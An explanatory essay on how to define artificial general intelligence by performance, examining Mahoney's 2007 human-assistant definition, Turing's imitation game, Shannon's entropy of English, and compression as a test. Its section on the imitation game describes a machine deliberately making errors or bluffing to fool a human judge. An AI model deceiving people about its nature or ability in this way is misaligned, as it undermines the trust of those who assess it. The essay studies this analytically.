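# Should an AI that does a human assistant's work as fast and as accurately count as general intelligence?

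## What a performance definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can handle a wide range of tasks rather than one kind. Researchers have used the term since the early 2000s without agreeing on how wide the range must be or how well the system must perform. A program might do everything a good human assistant does, such as answering mail, booking flights, finding a missing invoice and drafting an awkward letter, as quickly as the assistant and with as few mistakes. In 2007 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed a definition under which that program would be generally intelligent. Anyone who doubts this will probably want to know which tasks were included, which assistant the program was compared with, and how much computing power it used.

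### Narrow AI, general AI and the origin of the term

A narrow AI performs well on one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rated AI systems on their performance compared with people and on their range of tasks. Among narrow systems, they placed Deep Blue level with the top 1 per cent of skilled adults, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, above every human. They classed the chatbots of 2023 as general but rated their performance much lower, roughly level with an unskilled person.

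In *What is AGI?* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, considered whether enough narrow programs could add up to a general one. It imagined a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs of the day into one system, superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. MIRI conceded that most people are also far better than average at a few things and mediocre or worse at the rest. But the bundle would lack the ability to solve more or less arbitrary problems and to apply what it learned in one field to another. A definition that requires "everything a good assistant does" therefore has to specify whether that means the tasks an assistant did last year, which a big enough bundle might cover, or whatever the employer asks for next, which no bundle is sure to cover.

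The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about future wars. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can work in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. Apart from the comparison with the brain, this is already a definition by performance.

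Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and the term was coined a second time. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin around 2002 under the working title "Real AI", which seemed too provocative. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001. The existing term, "strong AI", implied that everything else was weak, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel liked that the new term echoed the "general intelligence" IQ tests are supposed to measure, but he never thought "general" was quite accurate, because any real system will be better at some problems than at others.

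The term AGI was partly polemical. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Scientific American, in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that it caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's work, and points out that the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people, because she says different problems call for different abilities, and some of these conflict. Young children learn fast and plan badly, perhaps for related reasons. If Gopnik is right, a definition of AGI cannot describe a single quantity that people have and machines might acquire, but it can still specify what a machine must be able to do.

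### Four things to fix

An operational definition says which observations or tests decide whether a term applies. MIRI's examples for AGI include making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and earning a degree at a human university. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on whether an AI passed such a test. The debate over GPT-4 shows why they need that kind of agreement. In 2023, Microsoft researchers announced that the language model showed "sparks" of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that both sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

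An operational definition can also be precise but wrong. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that building a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual endeavor. Such machines were later built, but they could only play chess. Chess had seemed a good test because people who play it well can also do many other things, which was not true of the machines.

Most performance definitions use some version of the phrase "human-level". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) identifies four gaps in that phrase: there is no standard set of tasks, no well-defined human to compare with, no agreed way of combining different abilities and no fixed budget of resources. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems right about the phrase on its own. A definition can still fill the four gaps by stipulation,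 though somebody else will fill them differently.

A performance definition has to specify which tasks a system must do and whether they include physical work. Morris and colleagues don't require physical work, so a system need not pass the coffee test, but they do require the ability to learn new skills. They don't specify which tasks to use or how many a system must master before it stops being narrow, and Morris told Scientific American that choosing the tasks was still a matter of research. It also matters whether the system has seen the tasks before. Burnell and colleagues want test questions kept private, because a system that saw the answers in training can score well without general ability.

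A performance definition has to specify **the human comparator**, the person or group whose performance the machine must match. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues compare only with adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. The choice can change whether a system passes. A program that translates Portuguese contracts better than 99 adults in 100 may still be worse than most legal translators. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that no definition built around people is general, because human ability covers a small part of what an intelligence might do. This is a stronger objection to the word "general" than to the test. The employer in the opening example wants to know whether the program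 can do the job, and that doesn't depend on what other kinds of minds could do.

A performance definition of AGI has to specify whether "as good as a person" means as good on every task, on most tasks or on average. A program that is faster than a person at ninety-nine errands but hopeless at the hundredth could pass if the standard is most tasks, but would fail if it is every task. The definition also has to specify speed separately from accuracy. Burnell and colleagues observe that a system that books a flight in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours, even if both book the right flight. They also note that the same request can produce very different results on different runs, so one success is weak evidence that a system meets the standard.

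A performance definition of AGI has to specify which resources are allowed. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions and the same access to outside tools. This is harder than it sounds because a modern AI system consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. They would test the whole system, and they acknowledge the odd consequence that a model would count as more intelligent when its harness improved, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The definition also has to specify computing speed, memory and energy, which many definitions leave out.

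### The imitation game

The best-known early test of this kind is half a century older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The tasks are whatever can be put in a typed question, such as a request for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. Turing restricted the machines to digital computers but set no limit on their resources, allowing as much storage and speed as they needed. He expected that in about fifty years a machine with storage of about 10⁹ binary digits would hold an average interrogator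 to at most a 70 per cent chance of the right answer after five minutes. The standard is peculiar because the machine has to resemble a person, so doing better than one is a handicap. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing supposed that a machine built for the game would make such mistakes deliberately, since flawless arithmetic would give it away. A program that beats a human assistant on speed and accuracy could therefore lose the imitation game, and a much worse program could win it by bluffing. Morris and colleagues remark that in practice the test often shows how easy it is to fool people.

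### Prediction, code length and the entropy of English

Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of AGI, and his reasoning relies on information theory that Claude Shannon worked out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). To store a message in few bits (zeros and ones), one gives short codewords to likely symbols and long codewords to unlikely ones. The ideal length for a symbol with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 therefore takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3, and one that is certain needs none.

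The formula follows from the limited supply of codewords. If one symbol has the codeword 0, no other codeword can begin with 0, or the reader couldn't tell where each one ends. That uses up half of all possible codewords. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a three-bit codeword an eighth. The average message is shortest when each symbol's share of the possible codewords equals its probability.

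Shannon's own example has four symbols:

| Symbol | Probability | log₂(1/*p*) | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3 bits | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 3 bits | 111 |

The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per symbol. The message ABACABAD becomes 01001100100111, which is 14 bits for eight symbols. A code that ignores the probabilities and uses two bits for every symbol would need 16. If someone mistakes D for the common symbol and A for a rare one, and swaps their codewords, the same message takes 20 bits, so confident bad prediction makes the file longer than no prediction would.

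In ordinary text the probabilities change with every letter. After a *q* the letter *u* is nearly certain and costs almost nothing, while the first letter of a new sentence may cost several bits. Bits per character is the average of these costs over a text of *n* characters:

$$\text{bits per character} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

Here *p* is the probability the predictor gave to the character that came next. Few of these probabilities are exact powers of 1/2, but arithmetic coding encodes the whole text as a single binary fraction, and Mahoney notes in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that the result is within one bit of the ideal length. The remaining work in compressing text is prediction. The lowest average any predictor could reach is the entropy of the language.

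In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon began estimating that figure for English from letter statistics. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would take 4.76 bits to encode. Accounting for how common each letter is reduces this to 4.03 bits, and tables of letter pairs and triples reduce it to 3.32 and about 3.1. Tables for longer strings did not exist, so Shannon used a person instead, since anyone who speaks English implicitly knows a great many such statistics without being able to write them down.

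The subject guessed a passage letter by letter, trying again after each miss, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses for each letter. The passages were 100 random samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no earlier letters known, the best first guess is a space, which is right about 18 per cent of the time. In a further test, the subject knew the preceding 100 letters and got the next one on the first guess 80 times out of 100.

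Shannon used a thought experiment to convert guess counts into bits. An identical twin of the subject would make the same guesses, so the twin could rebuild the passage from the list of counts (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, ...). The list therefore holds the same information as the text, and it is easy to compress because most entries are 1. If *q*ᵢ is the share of letters that took *i* guesses, coding the list takes at most Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(1/*q*ᵢ) bits per letter, so the entropy of English cannot be higher than that. With 100 letters known, this upper limit was 1.3 bits. The counts show how the subject ranked the letters but not the probabilities behind the ranking. Many different sets of probabilities fit the same counts, and a second formula gave 0.6 bits as the lowest value consistent with the data. Shannon had proved that lower limit only for a perfect guesser, though rough calculations suggested that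 it would also hold for imperfect human guessers. His summary estimate was "of the order of one bit per letter".

Most later estimates are higher. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) reports 1.25 to 1.35 bits from Cover and King, whose subjects gambled on the next letter, 1.46 from a compression program, and 1.77 from a string-matching method. The two higher figures come from programs, which overestimate entropy when they predict imperfectly. Mahoney thinks the gambling figure is also too high, because people overrate the chances of rare events. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, he replayed the guessing game with computer models of known entropy and put the value for English at 1.1 bits or less.

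One bit per character is therefore a fair round number for how well a person predicts English, and it can serve as the human benchmark for a compression program. The figure applies to text without capitals or punctuation, which Mahoney estimates add about a quarter of a bit. Shannon found that people generally did somewhat worse on newspapers, scientific writing and poetry than on ordinary literary prose, so a program's score on an encyclopedia is only roughly comparable to a person's score on a biography.

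## The human-assistant definition of 2007

Mahoney proposed his definition on 18 April 2007, in a message to a mailing list for people who wanted to build AGI. The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, sponsored the list. Its director, Bruce Klein, was also president of Novamente, the company where Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AGI. Other members had their own projects. Stephen Reed, formerly of the AI company Cycorp, was writing a dialogue program that he hoped to teach in plain English.

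Mahoney had told the list that text compression and artificial intelligence were equivalent problems, and four members, D. P. Kingma, Mark Waser, James Ratcliff and David Clark, had raised doubts. Before answering them, he restated what he meant by AGI by describing a product.

### A computer without files

The product Mahoney described was an operating system for personal computers. An AGI running on the PC would perform "the same tasks as a human assistant, at least as fast and as accurately". "You ask it to do work and it obeys," Mahoney wrote. The owner would no longer see files, programs or windows.

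He gave four examples of such work. The owner could ask the computer to write a research paper on some topic and submit it, to find consulting work and make money, or to compose music and play it. The owner could also hold a scrambled Rubik's cube up to a camera, show the computer five of the six sides, and ask it to display the sixth.

The equipment was an internet connection, a monitor, a keyboard, a mouse, speakers, and perhaps a microphone and a camera. Mahoney thought the microphone and camera would add almost nothing to the difficulty, because the system would need to understand video on the internet anyway. The system did not need a body or the ability to control one, but it had to understand pictures or descriptions of people running, eating or falling in love. It could also be distributed over many machines, so the definition does not specify how much hardware it could use.

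Mahoney wanted the system to complement the human mind, not copy it. It was meant to improve how people communicate with computers and, through them, with much of the world. So he required one thing that no human assistant can do unaided, which is to generate images for people to look at. The job he described also leaves out fetching parcels, so it is not quite a human assistant's job. The nearest human equivalent is a remote assistant whom the employer never meets.

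In the same message he proposed text and video compression as tests for such a system. Anyone can measure compression, which is an advantage because there is no agreed way to score a week of an assistant's work.

Some members doubted that the list needed a definition. When the subject came up again six days later, Goertzel called it a red herring, because people can play for hours with the difference between a cup and a bowl. Mike Tintner disagreed, saying that even a wrong definition was useful if it set concrete challenges and focused the mind. Ratcliff admitted he was stuck on what an AGI was supposed to do, since he could think of nothing between a single limited task, such as compression, and "the overwhelming goal of Everything". An assistant's job could reasonably fill that gap. It is broad, but employers hire for it every day and have some idea of when it is being done badly.

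### Clark's objection to the Turing test

Mahoney had appealed to Turing in defending compression, and Clark replied that the Turing test was obviously not good enough for AGI. He asked why an AGI would waste its time learning to lie, get sums wrong and fake a bad memory to pass a test, and why its makers would spend money reproducing the worst aspects of being human. Mahoney agreed that "these are all good reasons to use a different test."

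The human-assistant definition avoids this objection because the words "at least" make human performance a minimum. Mahoney's assistant can therefore meet the definition even if its arithmetic is flawless, which would reveal it as a machine in Turing's game.

The agreement was more awkward for the rest of Mahoney's case. In his essay on text compression, Mahoney argues that ideal compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, so someone who doubts the Turing test has less reason to care about the equivalence. The assistant definition doesn't depend on the Turing test. A person could accept Clark's objection, reject compression as a test and still want to know whether a machine can do an assistant's work.

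Even with Clark's objection, the test still partly involves human nature. An assistant who drafts a letter of condolence has to know what would hurt the person reading it. A machine in the same job needs an accurate idea of how people feel and what they forget, but it doesn't have to pretend to feel or forget anything itself.

Clark also thought a test was poor if it required a machine to do things no human could, since it would fail programs that were plainly intelligent and useful. He was objecting to compression as a test, because a decompressor must reproduce its predictions exactly and people can't. Mahoney replied that a computer that can make the predictions can easily repeat them exactly. But Clark's principle also applies to one of Mahoney's sample tasks.

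### Which assistant, and how much of the job

"A human assistant" might be a temp who answers the phone or a research assistant with a doctorate. Mahoney uses the singular, but his four tasks suggest several assistants, since hardly anyone does all four well. Someone who can write a publishable paper may be unable to play music, and if that person is the standard, the machine doesn't need to be musical either. If the machine is instead compared with a scholar on the paper, a consultant on the consulting and a composer on the music, it has to equal several professionals at once, which no human assistant does.

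Employers solve this problem by hiring for a particular post. One who wants letters answered and trips booked will compare the machine with people who do that for a living, and won't much care about other skills, such as music. The result is clear but applies only to that employer, because a machine could be as good as the assistant in a dentist's office and still be useless to a biologist.

Mahoney didn't say whether the machine must match the assistant on every task. Read literally, "the same tasks" means all of them, which is stricter than anything employers ask of people. Under this rule, a new assistant who did everything better than the last one except spreadsheets would fail. Averaging across tasks is too lenient, because a machine could make up for losing an important client by being extremely fast at an unimportant task. A sensible rule would probably give more weight to common tasks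 and to those where failure does the most harm, and set a minimum standard for each task. Mahoney gave no such rule, and writing one would require many decisions about what assistants are for.

Even with a rule, nobody can test every task. Ratcliff suggested drawing up a list of perhaps 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty and testing an AGI on 100 of them. If the 100 are chosen at random, a machine that passes them all might still be unable to do 28 of the 1,000, because a machine with that many failures has about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. A sample of this size can show that a machine does nearly everything on the list, but not that it does everything, and it provides no evidence about tasks that are not on the list.

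### The hidden side of the cube

Five sides of a cube don't always determine the hidden sixth, although the cube looks like the most objective of the four tasks. The owner can turn the cube round to check the answer, whereas a research paper may be good or bad in many ways.

A Rubik's cube has six centre pieces, eight corner pieces with three stickers each, and twelve edge pieces with two. Suppose the camera has captured every side but the bottom. The bottom centre is easy to work out, because it must have the one colour missing from the other five centres. The four bottom corners are also easy, because each shows two of its three stickers. Two corner pieces may share a pair of colours, such as white and red, but the pair runs clockwise round one piece and anticlockwise round the other, so the order of the visible colours identifies the piece and its third colour.

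The bottom edges are harder, since each shows only one sticker. The camera has seen both stickers on the other eight edge pieces, so a careful observer knows which four pieces are left, but not always where each one is. Suppose three of the visible stickers are white and belong to the white-red, white-blue and white-orange pieces. The bottom side then has a red, a blue and an orange sticker in those three places, but the observer can't tell their order from the visible colours.

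The mechanics of the cube rule out some of the orders. Simon Fraser University's *The Fundamental Theorem of Cubology* gives three conditions that any position must meet if someone is to reach it by turning the faces of a solved cube:

1. The rearrangement of the corners and the rearrangement of the edges must both amount to an even number of swaps, or both to an odd number.
2. The number of corners twisted clockwise must equal the number twisted anticlockwise, give or take a multiple of three.
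3. The number of flipped edges must be even.

Swapping only the white-red and white-blue pieces breaks the first condition. Cycling all three pieces doesn't, because a cycle of three amounts to two swaps. The second condition still holds because the corners don't move. The third holds because every piece still has its white sticker on the visible side, so none has flipped relative to the original position. The pieces can cycle in either direction, so, counting the original order, there are three legal bottom sides for the same five visible ones.

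In the forum thread *Visualizing a Rubik's Cube*, one contributor was convinced that any four sides determine the whole cube. Another replied with two sequences of turns that produce cubes that match on five sides but differ on the sixth.

It is possible to count how often this happens. Four stickers on four different edge pieces can appear in the visible places in 24 × 22 × 20 × 18 = 190,080 ways, all equally likely on a well-scrambled cube. The result depends on how many of them share a colour:

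| Visible stickers on the four hidden-side edges | Share of scrambled cubes | Legal hidden sides |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same colour | 0.08% | 12 |
| Exactly three the same colour | 5.2% | 3 |
| Two pairs of matching colours | 5.5% | 2 |
| Any other combination | 89.3% | 1 |

Roughly one cube in nine is therefore ambiguous. Even a perfect reasoner, who must guess on those cubes, will name the true hidden side only about 94 per cent of the time.

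Accuracy therefore depends on what the owner has asked for. If the task is to display the actual hidden side, 94 per cent is the best possible score, and an examiner who expects 100 is setting the kind of hoop Clark complained about. If the task is to display any side consistent with the other five, 100 per cent is possible. If the task is to report what the five sides establish, the program should show all the possibilities for an ambiguous cube. Displaying one of them with confidence is then a mistake even when it happens to be right, and a good human assistant would probably ask to see the hidden side instead.

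Mahoney's wording reduces the problem a little, because he asked only for human accuracy, and humans can't see through the cube either. But the standard then depends heavily on which human is used for comparison. Most human assistants couldn't work out the hidden side in their heads, and a program that got one cube in ten right might beat them. An experienced solver with a pencil and half an hour might reach the full 94 per cent.

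The definition leaves even more unspecified for the other three tasks. Accuracy in a research paper could mean that it contains no false statements or that a journal accepts it, and journals sometimes accept false papers. Money earned is a convenient measure of consulting, but a consultant can earn a lot this month by giving advice that ruins the client next year. It is hard to say what accuracy would mean for a piece of music, unless it means playing the notes as written. A journal may take months to review a paper however quickly the machine wrote it, so a fair comparison of speed would count only working time.

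### Whether an AGI has to obey

Under a literal reading of Mahoney's message, a machine that could do all of an assistant's work but declined to do some of it would not be an AGI, while a more compliant machine of the same ability would be. Obedience is an odd requirement in a definition of intelligence, since nobody concludes that an assistant is stupid for refusing to submit a paper containing invented data.

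Mahoney probably included obedience because he was describing an operating system, which people reasonably expect to do what they tell it. Obedience is a sensible requirement for a product, but a test of ability that requires it gives the same score to a machine that won't do a task and one that can't. An examiner can separate the two by choosing requests that a decent assistant would carry out and by recording refusals separately from failures. Some cooperation is still necessary, because an examiner can't assess a machine that ignores every request.

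Doing what an employer wants also takes a lot of judgement. An assistant told to "find consulting work and make money" understands without being told that this doesn't include selling the employer's car or promising clients a report that nobody can write. A machine that followed the instruction literally and missed these limits would be perfectly obedient but a bad assistant. So part of what looks like obedience in Mahoney's example is the ability to interpret a vague request, which does belong in a test of intelligence.

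Mahoney has since become gloomy about machines that do what people ask. In *The Future of AI* (Mahoney, 2025), he predicts that AI will kill us by giving us everything we want, in a virtual world where "magic genies" grant every wish except happiness. This is an argument against wanting such a machine, but it gives no reason to think the machine would be unintelligent.

### Four programs behind one screen

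A developer could satisfy Mahoney's specific examples with four separate programs, one each for writing papers, bidding for freelance work, composing music and reading cubes. A simple hidden menu would pass each request to the right program. Since Mahoney's operating system doesn't show its owner any programs, the owner might never find out. This is MIRI's "Kludge AI" with an easy-to-use interface, and most people on the mailing list would have refused to call it AGI.

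In an October interview, *Ben Goertzel*, Nason (2007) asked Goertzel what artificial general intelligence was. Goertzel answered that a general program can work out how to handle a new kind of problem by itself, while a narrow one needs someone to change it first. He attributed the opposite view to the computer scientists Marvin Minsky and Danny Hillis, who had said that intelligence is "a lot of little things". On that view, researchers could solve many small problems separately and combine the solutions. Goertzel didn't think this would work.

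Goertzel's reasons had partly to do with computing resources. Novamente's design combined three methods: one for logical reasoning under uncertainty, one for learning new programs, and one for deciding what deserved attention. He told Nason that each could in principle lead to a thinking machine on its own, but would need exponentially more resources as problems became more complex. The methods could avoid this in most cases by passing parts of a problem to one another, which required that they be designed together from the start.

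If Goertzel was right, nobody will build a bundle of separate programs that can do an assistant's whole job. That prediction about engineering doesn't count against Mahoney's definition, because a bundle that couldn't do the whole job wouldn't meet it. If he was wrong and somebody does build one that can, it will answer the letters, win the contracts and learn the new booking system when the old one shuts down. There would then seem to be no grounds for calling it narrow, other than a dislike of how it works inside.

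A bundle of that quality would need much more than a menu. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay about building AI from many specialist models, lists some difficulties of coordinating them: choosing which specialist to use, keeping track of context as work moves between them, and managing the sequence of steps. Suppose the owner asks for a song on Monday and a paper for a client on Tuesday, and on Wednesday says, "Make it less gloomy and send it to them with what we agreed." The machine has to work out that "it" is the paper, who "they" are, and what the agreement was. None of the four specialists has all this information. A coordinating program that could supply it for any request the owner might make would already have much of the general ability that the specialists lack.

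The objection is much stronger against the four examples when they are used as the test. A developer who knows the tasks in advance can write a program for each, and success then shows only that the developer prepared well. Tintner proposed a remedy for a much simpler machine, a maze-running robot. Its makers would program it for basic mazes, and other teams would then test it on mazes with ramps, underpasses and traffic lights that its rules didn't cover. An assistant could be tested the same way, with strangers writing the requests after the developers have finished. Of Mahoney's four tasks, consulting comes closest to this, because clients ask for whatever they need. But a program could still earn its money by bidding only for translation jobs.

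## Text and video compression as a test of general intelligence

Eight years before his message to the mailing list, Mahoney argued in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999) that the size of a compressed file could replace the Turing test.

The paper criticised the Loebner competition, an annual contest in which judges typed messages to machines and people and ranked them from most to least human. In 1998 the winning machine outranked a person in 15 per cent of the possible pairings of judges and people. The transcripts suggest that this had little to do with intelligence. Some of the people claimed to be computers, and one always replied to the judge's second-to-last message. Some machines steered the conversation towards a prepared life story, and one imitated a paranoid patient by producing incoherent text. A judge could have identified most of the machines by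 their lack of typing errors.

### From probabilities to conversation

Mahoney's argument starts with a model that can give the probability *P* of any string of text, including a whole dialogue. When a judge asks a question *q*, the model can work out the probability of each possible answer *a* from two of those numbers:

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

Here *P*(*q*) is the probability that a dialogue begins with the question, and *P*(*qa*) is the probability that it begins with the question followed by that answer. Suppose that 1,000 dialogues in a billion begin with "What colour are roses?", and that people answer "red" in 700 of them, "pink" in 200 and "all sorts" in 100. The probability of "red" given the question is 700/1,000, or 0.7. A machine that says "red" 70 per cent of the time, "pink" 20 per cent and "all sorts" 10 per cent gives each answer as often as people do. For the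 next question, it repeats the calculation, using everything said so far as *q*.

A text compressor uses the preceding characters to assign a probability to each possible next character. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the characters in a string gives the probability of the whole string. The compressor normally uses these probabilities to shorten a file, but it can also generate text by drawing each new character at random according to them.

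Ordinary prose contains few dialogues with judges, so Mahoney also needed to show that predicting prose takes the same knowledge as answering questions. His example was the unfinished sentence "roses are r", which a reader can complete by knowing that a vowel usually follows an initial *r*, that an adjective is likely after "are", that roses have colours, and that they are typically red. Answering a question about roses takes much of the same knowledge.

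His experimental evidence was weaker. Mahoney took a Thomas Hardy novel and swapped letters within words, then words, then phrases, to see how much longer each compression program's output became. He concluded that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning, because disrupting these lengthened their output more. But the leading type of program at the time predicted each character from only about the previous five. Swapping two phrases creates unfamiliar runs of letters where they join the rest of the text, and these could lengthen a program's output even if it used no information about meaning. The best program needed 1.94 bits per character for the Hardy novel and 1.86 for *Alice in Wonderland*. Mahoney's threshold for AI was then 1.3, the upper limit from experiments with human readers.

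### How a machine could win the imitation game

Mahoney modelled the judge as someone who has two transcripts, knows that one came from a person, and doesn't know how machines talk. The judge can therefore only compare how probable each transcript would be if a person had written it. Let *J*(*x*) be the probability the judge assigns to a person producing transcript *x*. If the machine's transcript is *m* and the person's is *c*, then by Bayes' rule the odds that *m* is the human one are *J*(*m*)/*J*(*c*).

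Taking logarithms turns this into a comparison of surprise. An answer *x* surprises the judge by log₂(1/*J*(*x*)) bits, the same formula as for ideal code length. If the machine's answers follow the probabilities *M* and the person's follow *L*, the average surprises are

$$H_J(M)=\sum_x M(x)\log_2\frac{1}{J(x)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_J(L)=\sum_x L(x)\log_2\frac{1}{J(x)}$$

*H*<sub>J</sub>(*M*) and *H*<sub>J</sub>(*L*) are cross-entropies, which measure average surprise when outcomes follow one set of probabilities and the surprise is calculated from another. The machine wins on average when *H*<sub>J</sub>(*M*) is less than *H*<sub>J</sub>(*L*), meaning the judge finds the machine less surprising than the person. A perfect copy of the person only ties, and the judge then guesses wrong half the time.

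A machine can do better than tie. Suppose the judge's expectations about roses are exactly right:

| Answer | Probability for a person | Surprise to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 0.7 | 0.515 bits |
| "Pink" | 0.2 | 2.322 bits |
| "All sorts" | 0.1 | 3.322 bits |

The person's answers surprise the judge by 1.16 bits on average, while a machine that always says "red" wins because it surprises the judge by only 0.515 bits. If the judge's expectations are wrong, the person's answers become even more surprising, and the machine can win more easily.

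In compression, people write the text and the machine's probabilities set the code lengths, so the score is *H*<sub>M</sub>(*L*). The machine that always says "red" gives "pink" a probability of zero, so it has no codeword for "pink" and can't encode the human answers. A more cautious machine that gives "red" a probability of 0.9 and the other answers 0.05 each needs 1.40 bits per answer. The true probabilities need 1.16 bits, and any others need more. This is why Mahoney called optimal compression harder than the imitation game. Giving the safest answer every time can fool a judge, but it makes the compressed file longer.

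The result depends on the judge assuming nothing about machines. Mahoney thought a fair test required this, since the judge and the contestants shouldn't communicate beforehand. A judge who had met a few chatbots would probably become suspicious after twenty safe answers in a row, and the machine would then have to vary its answers as people do.

### One gigabyte of text

For the 2007 version, Mahoney required the program to compress 1 GB of text (a billion characters) losslessly to about 1 bit per character, or 125 MB, with no initial training. That size includes the decompressor, the program that restores the text. Without this rule, a developer could store the whole text in the decompressor and shrink the compressed file to nothing. A developer can still add a dictionary or some rules of grammar, but these only help if they save more space than they take up. The four sample tasks for the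 assistant had no similar protection against developers preparing for them in advance.

Mahoney chose a gigabyte because he estimated that people encounter about that much language by adulthood. He didn't allow more because a program with far more text could make up for slow learning by brute force. His example was a Google language model that used five-word sequences and was trained on 10 terabytes, ten thousand times his limit. Mahoney explains in his essay on the benchmark that, with enough text, a program can estimate a sentence's probability by counting how often it occurs. People, however, can judge sentences they have never seen. Clark had objected that a huge statistical database might recognise grammatical English and still be far from AGI, and Mahoney replied that this was why he limited the data.

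The limit tests how efficiently a machine learns, which the human-assistant definition doesn't mention. If the work is done on time, an employer has no reason to care whether the machine read one lifetime of text or ten thousand. So a machine could do the whole job and still fail the compression test because it needed too much text to learn.

The target of 1 bit per character is also stricter for an untrained program than for a person, because Shannon's subjects had been reading English for years before they guessed their first letter. The program starts without that experience, and its early mistakes count towards the average. If the first tenth of the file took 2 bits per character, the rest would have to average 0.89, which is better than the human figure Mahoney wanted the program to match.

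Mahoney required the assistant to work at least as fast as a person, but his text compression test has a much looser speed requirement. He set no time limit for compression and allowed the decompressor 20 years to produce a billion characters. That is about 1.6 characters a second, the pace of a slow typist, so a program could pass the text test and still be too slow for the assistant's job.

### Twenty years of films

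Mahoney expected that a good video compressor would need to understand plots, morals and human emotions. He proposed testing whether one could compress 275 terabytes of DVD-quality video to 800 MB. That much video would take 20 years to watch at 16 hours a day, and is equivalent to nearly 60,000 two-hour films at 4.7 GB each. As with text, he capped the amount of video to rule out brute force.

The video test is lossy because most of the data in a video is noise that nobody can see. Mahoney estimated that the senses deliver about a billion bits a second, of which only about 10 reach long-term memory. A lossy compressor first applies a function *f* that keeps what people notice, then compresses the result losslessly. The JPEG format for photographs works this way, storing colour in less detail than brightness because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour.

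People would judge the quality. An audience watches a film and returns 24 hours later to watch either the same film or the restored version, with equal chances of each. The compressor passes if the audience correctly identifies which one it saw no more than 75 per cent of the time. This is fairly lenient, because viewers who knew the answer half the time and guessed the rest would score exactly 75 per cent on average.

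Mahoney's figure of 800 MB doesn't fit the rest of his description. He specified 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 20 years. Twenty years contain about 7,305 days, and 16 hours contain 57,600 seconds, so the total is 4.2 billion bits, or 526 MB. Counting all 24 hours gives 789 MB, so he seems to have used waking hours for the input and whole days for the output. The compressor therefore gets about 15 bits for each second of film instead of the 10 he intended.

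Mahoney called the 10 bits a rough guess, and he knew of nothing like Shannon's guessing game that could measure the true rate for video. Speech contains about 10 bits a second when transcribed and compressed, and he thought video should be similar or a little higher. The evidence he cited on memory gave much lower rates. The psychologist Tom Landauer had estimated the capacity of long-term memory at a billion bits, which is half a bit for each second of a lifetime. In Lionel Standing's experiment, people looked at 10,000 pictures over five days, for 5.6 seconds each, and remembered about 80 per cent of them two days later. Mahoney worked this out at 0.3 bits a second. He assumed 16 bits for each picture, which is nearly 3 bits for each second of looking, so the lower figure makes sense only if it includes the nights.

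The test requires fooling viewers only a day later, when they remember more than they will in ten years, so a rate well above Landauer's is reasonable. Even at 10 bits a second, a two-hour film would have to fit in 9 kilobytes, enough for about 12,000 words of well-compressed English. The compressor would in effect write a detailed description of the film, and the decompressor would have to remake the film from that description.

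### The mailing list's objections

Mark Waser objected that text can express the same knowledge in an almost unlimited number of ways. He thought that restoring the exact wording was far harder for an AI than keeping the meaning, and had no benefit. Mahoney answered that if a sentence has 1,000 possible wordings, choosing one of them adds only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). He also thought the requirement was fair because every competitor faced it.

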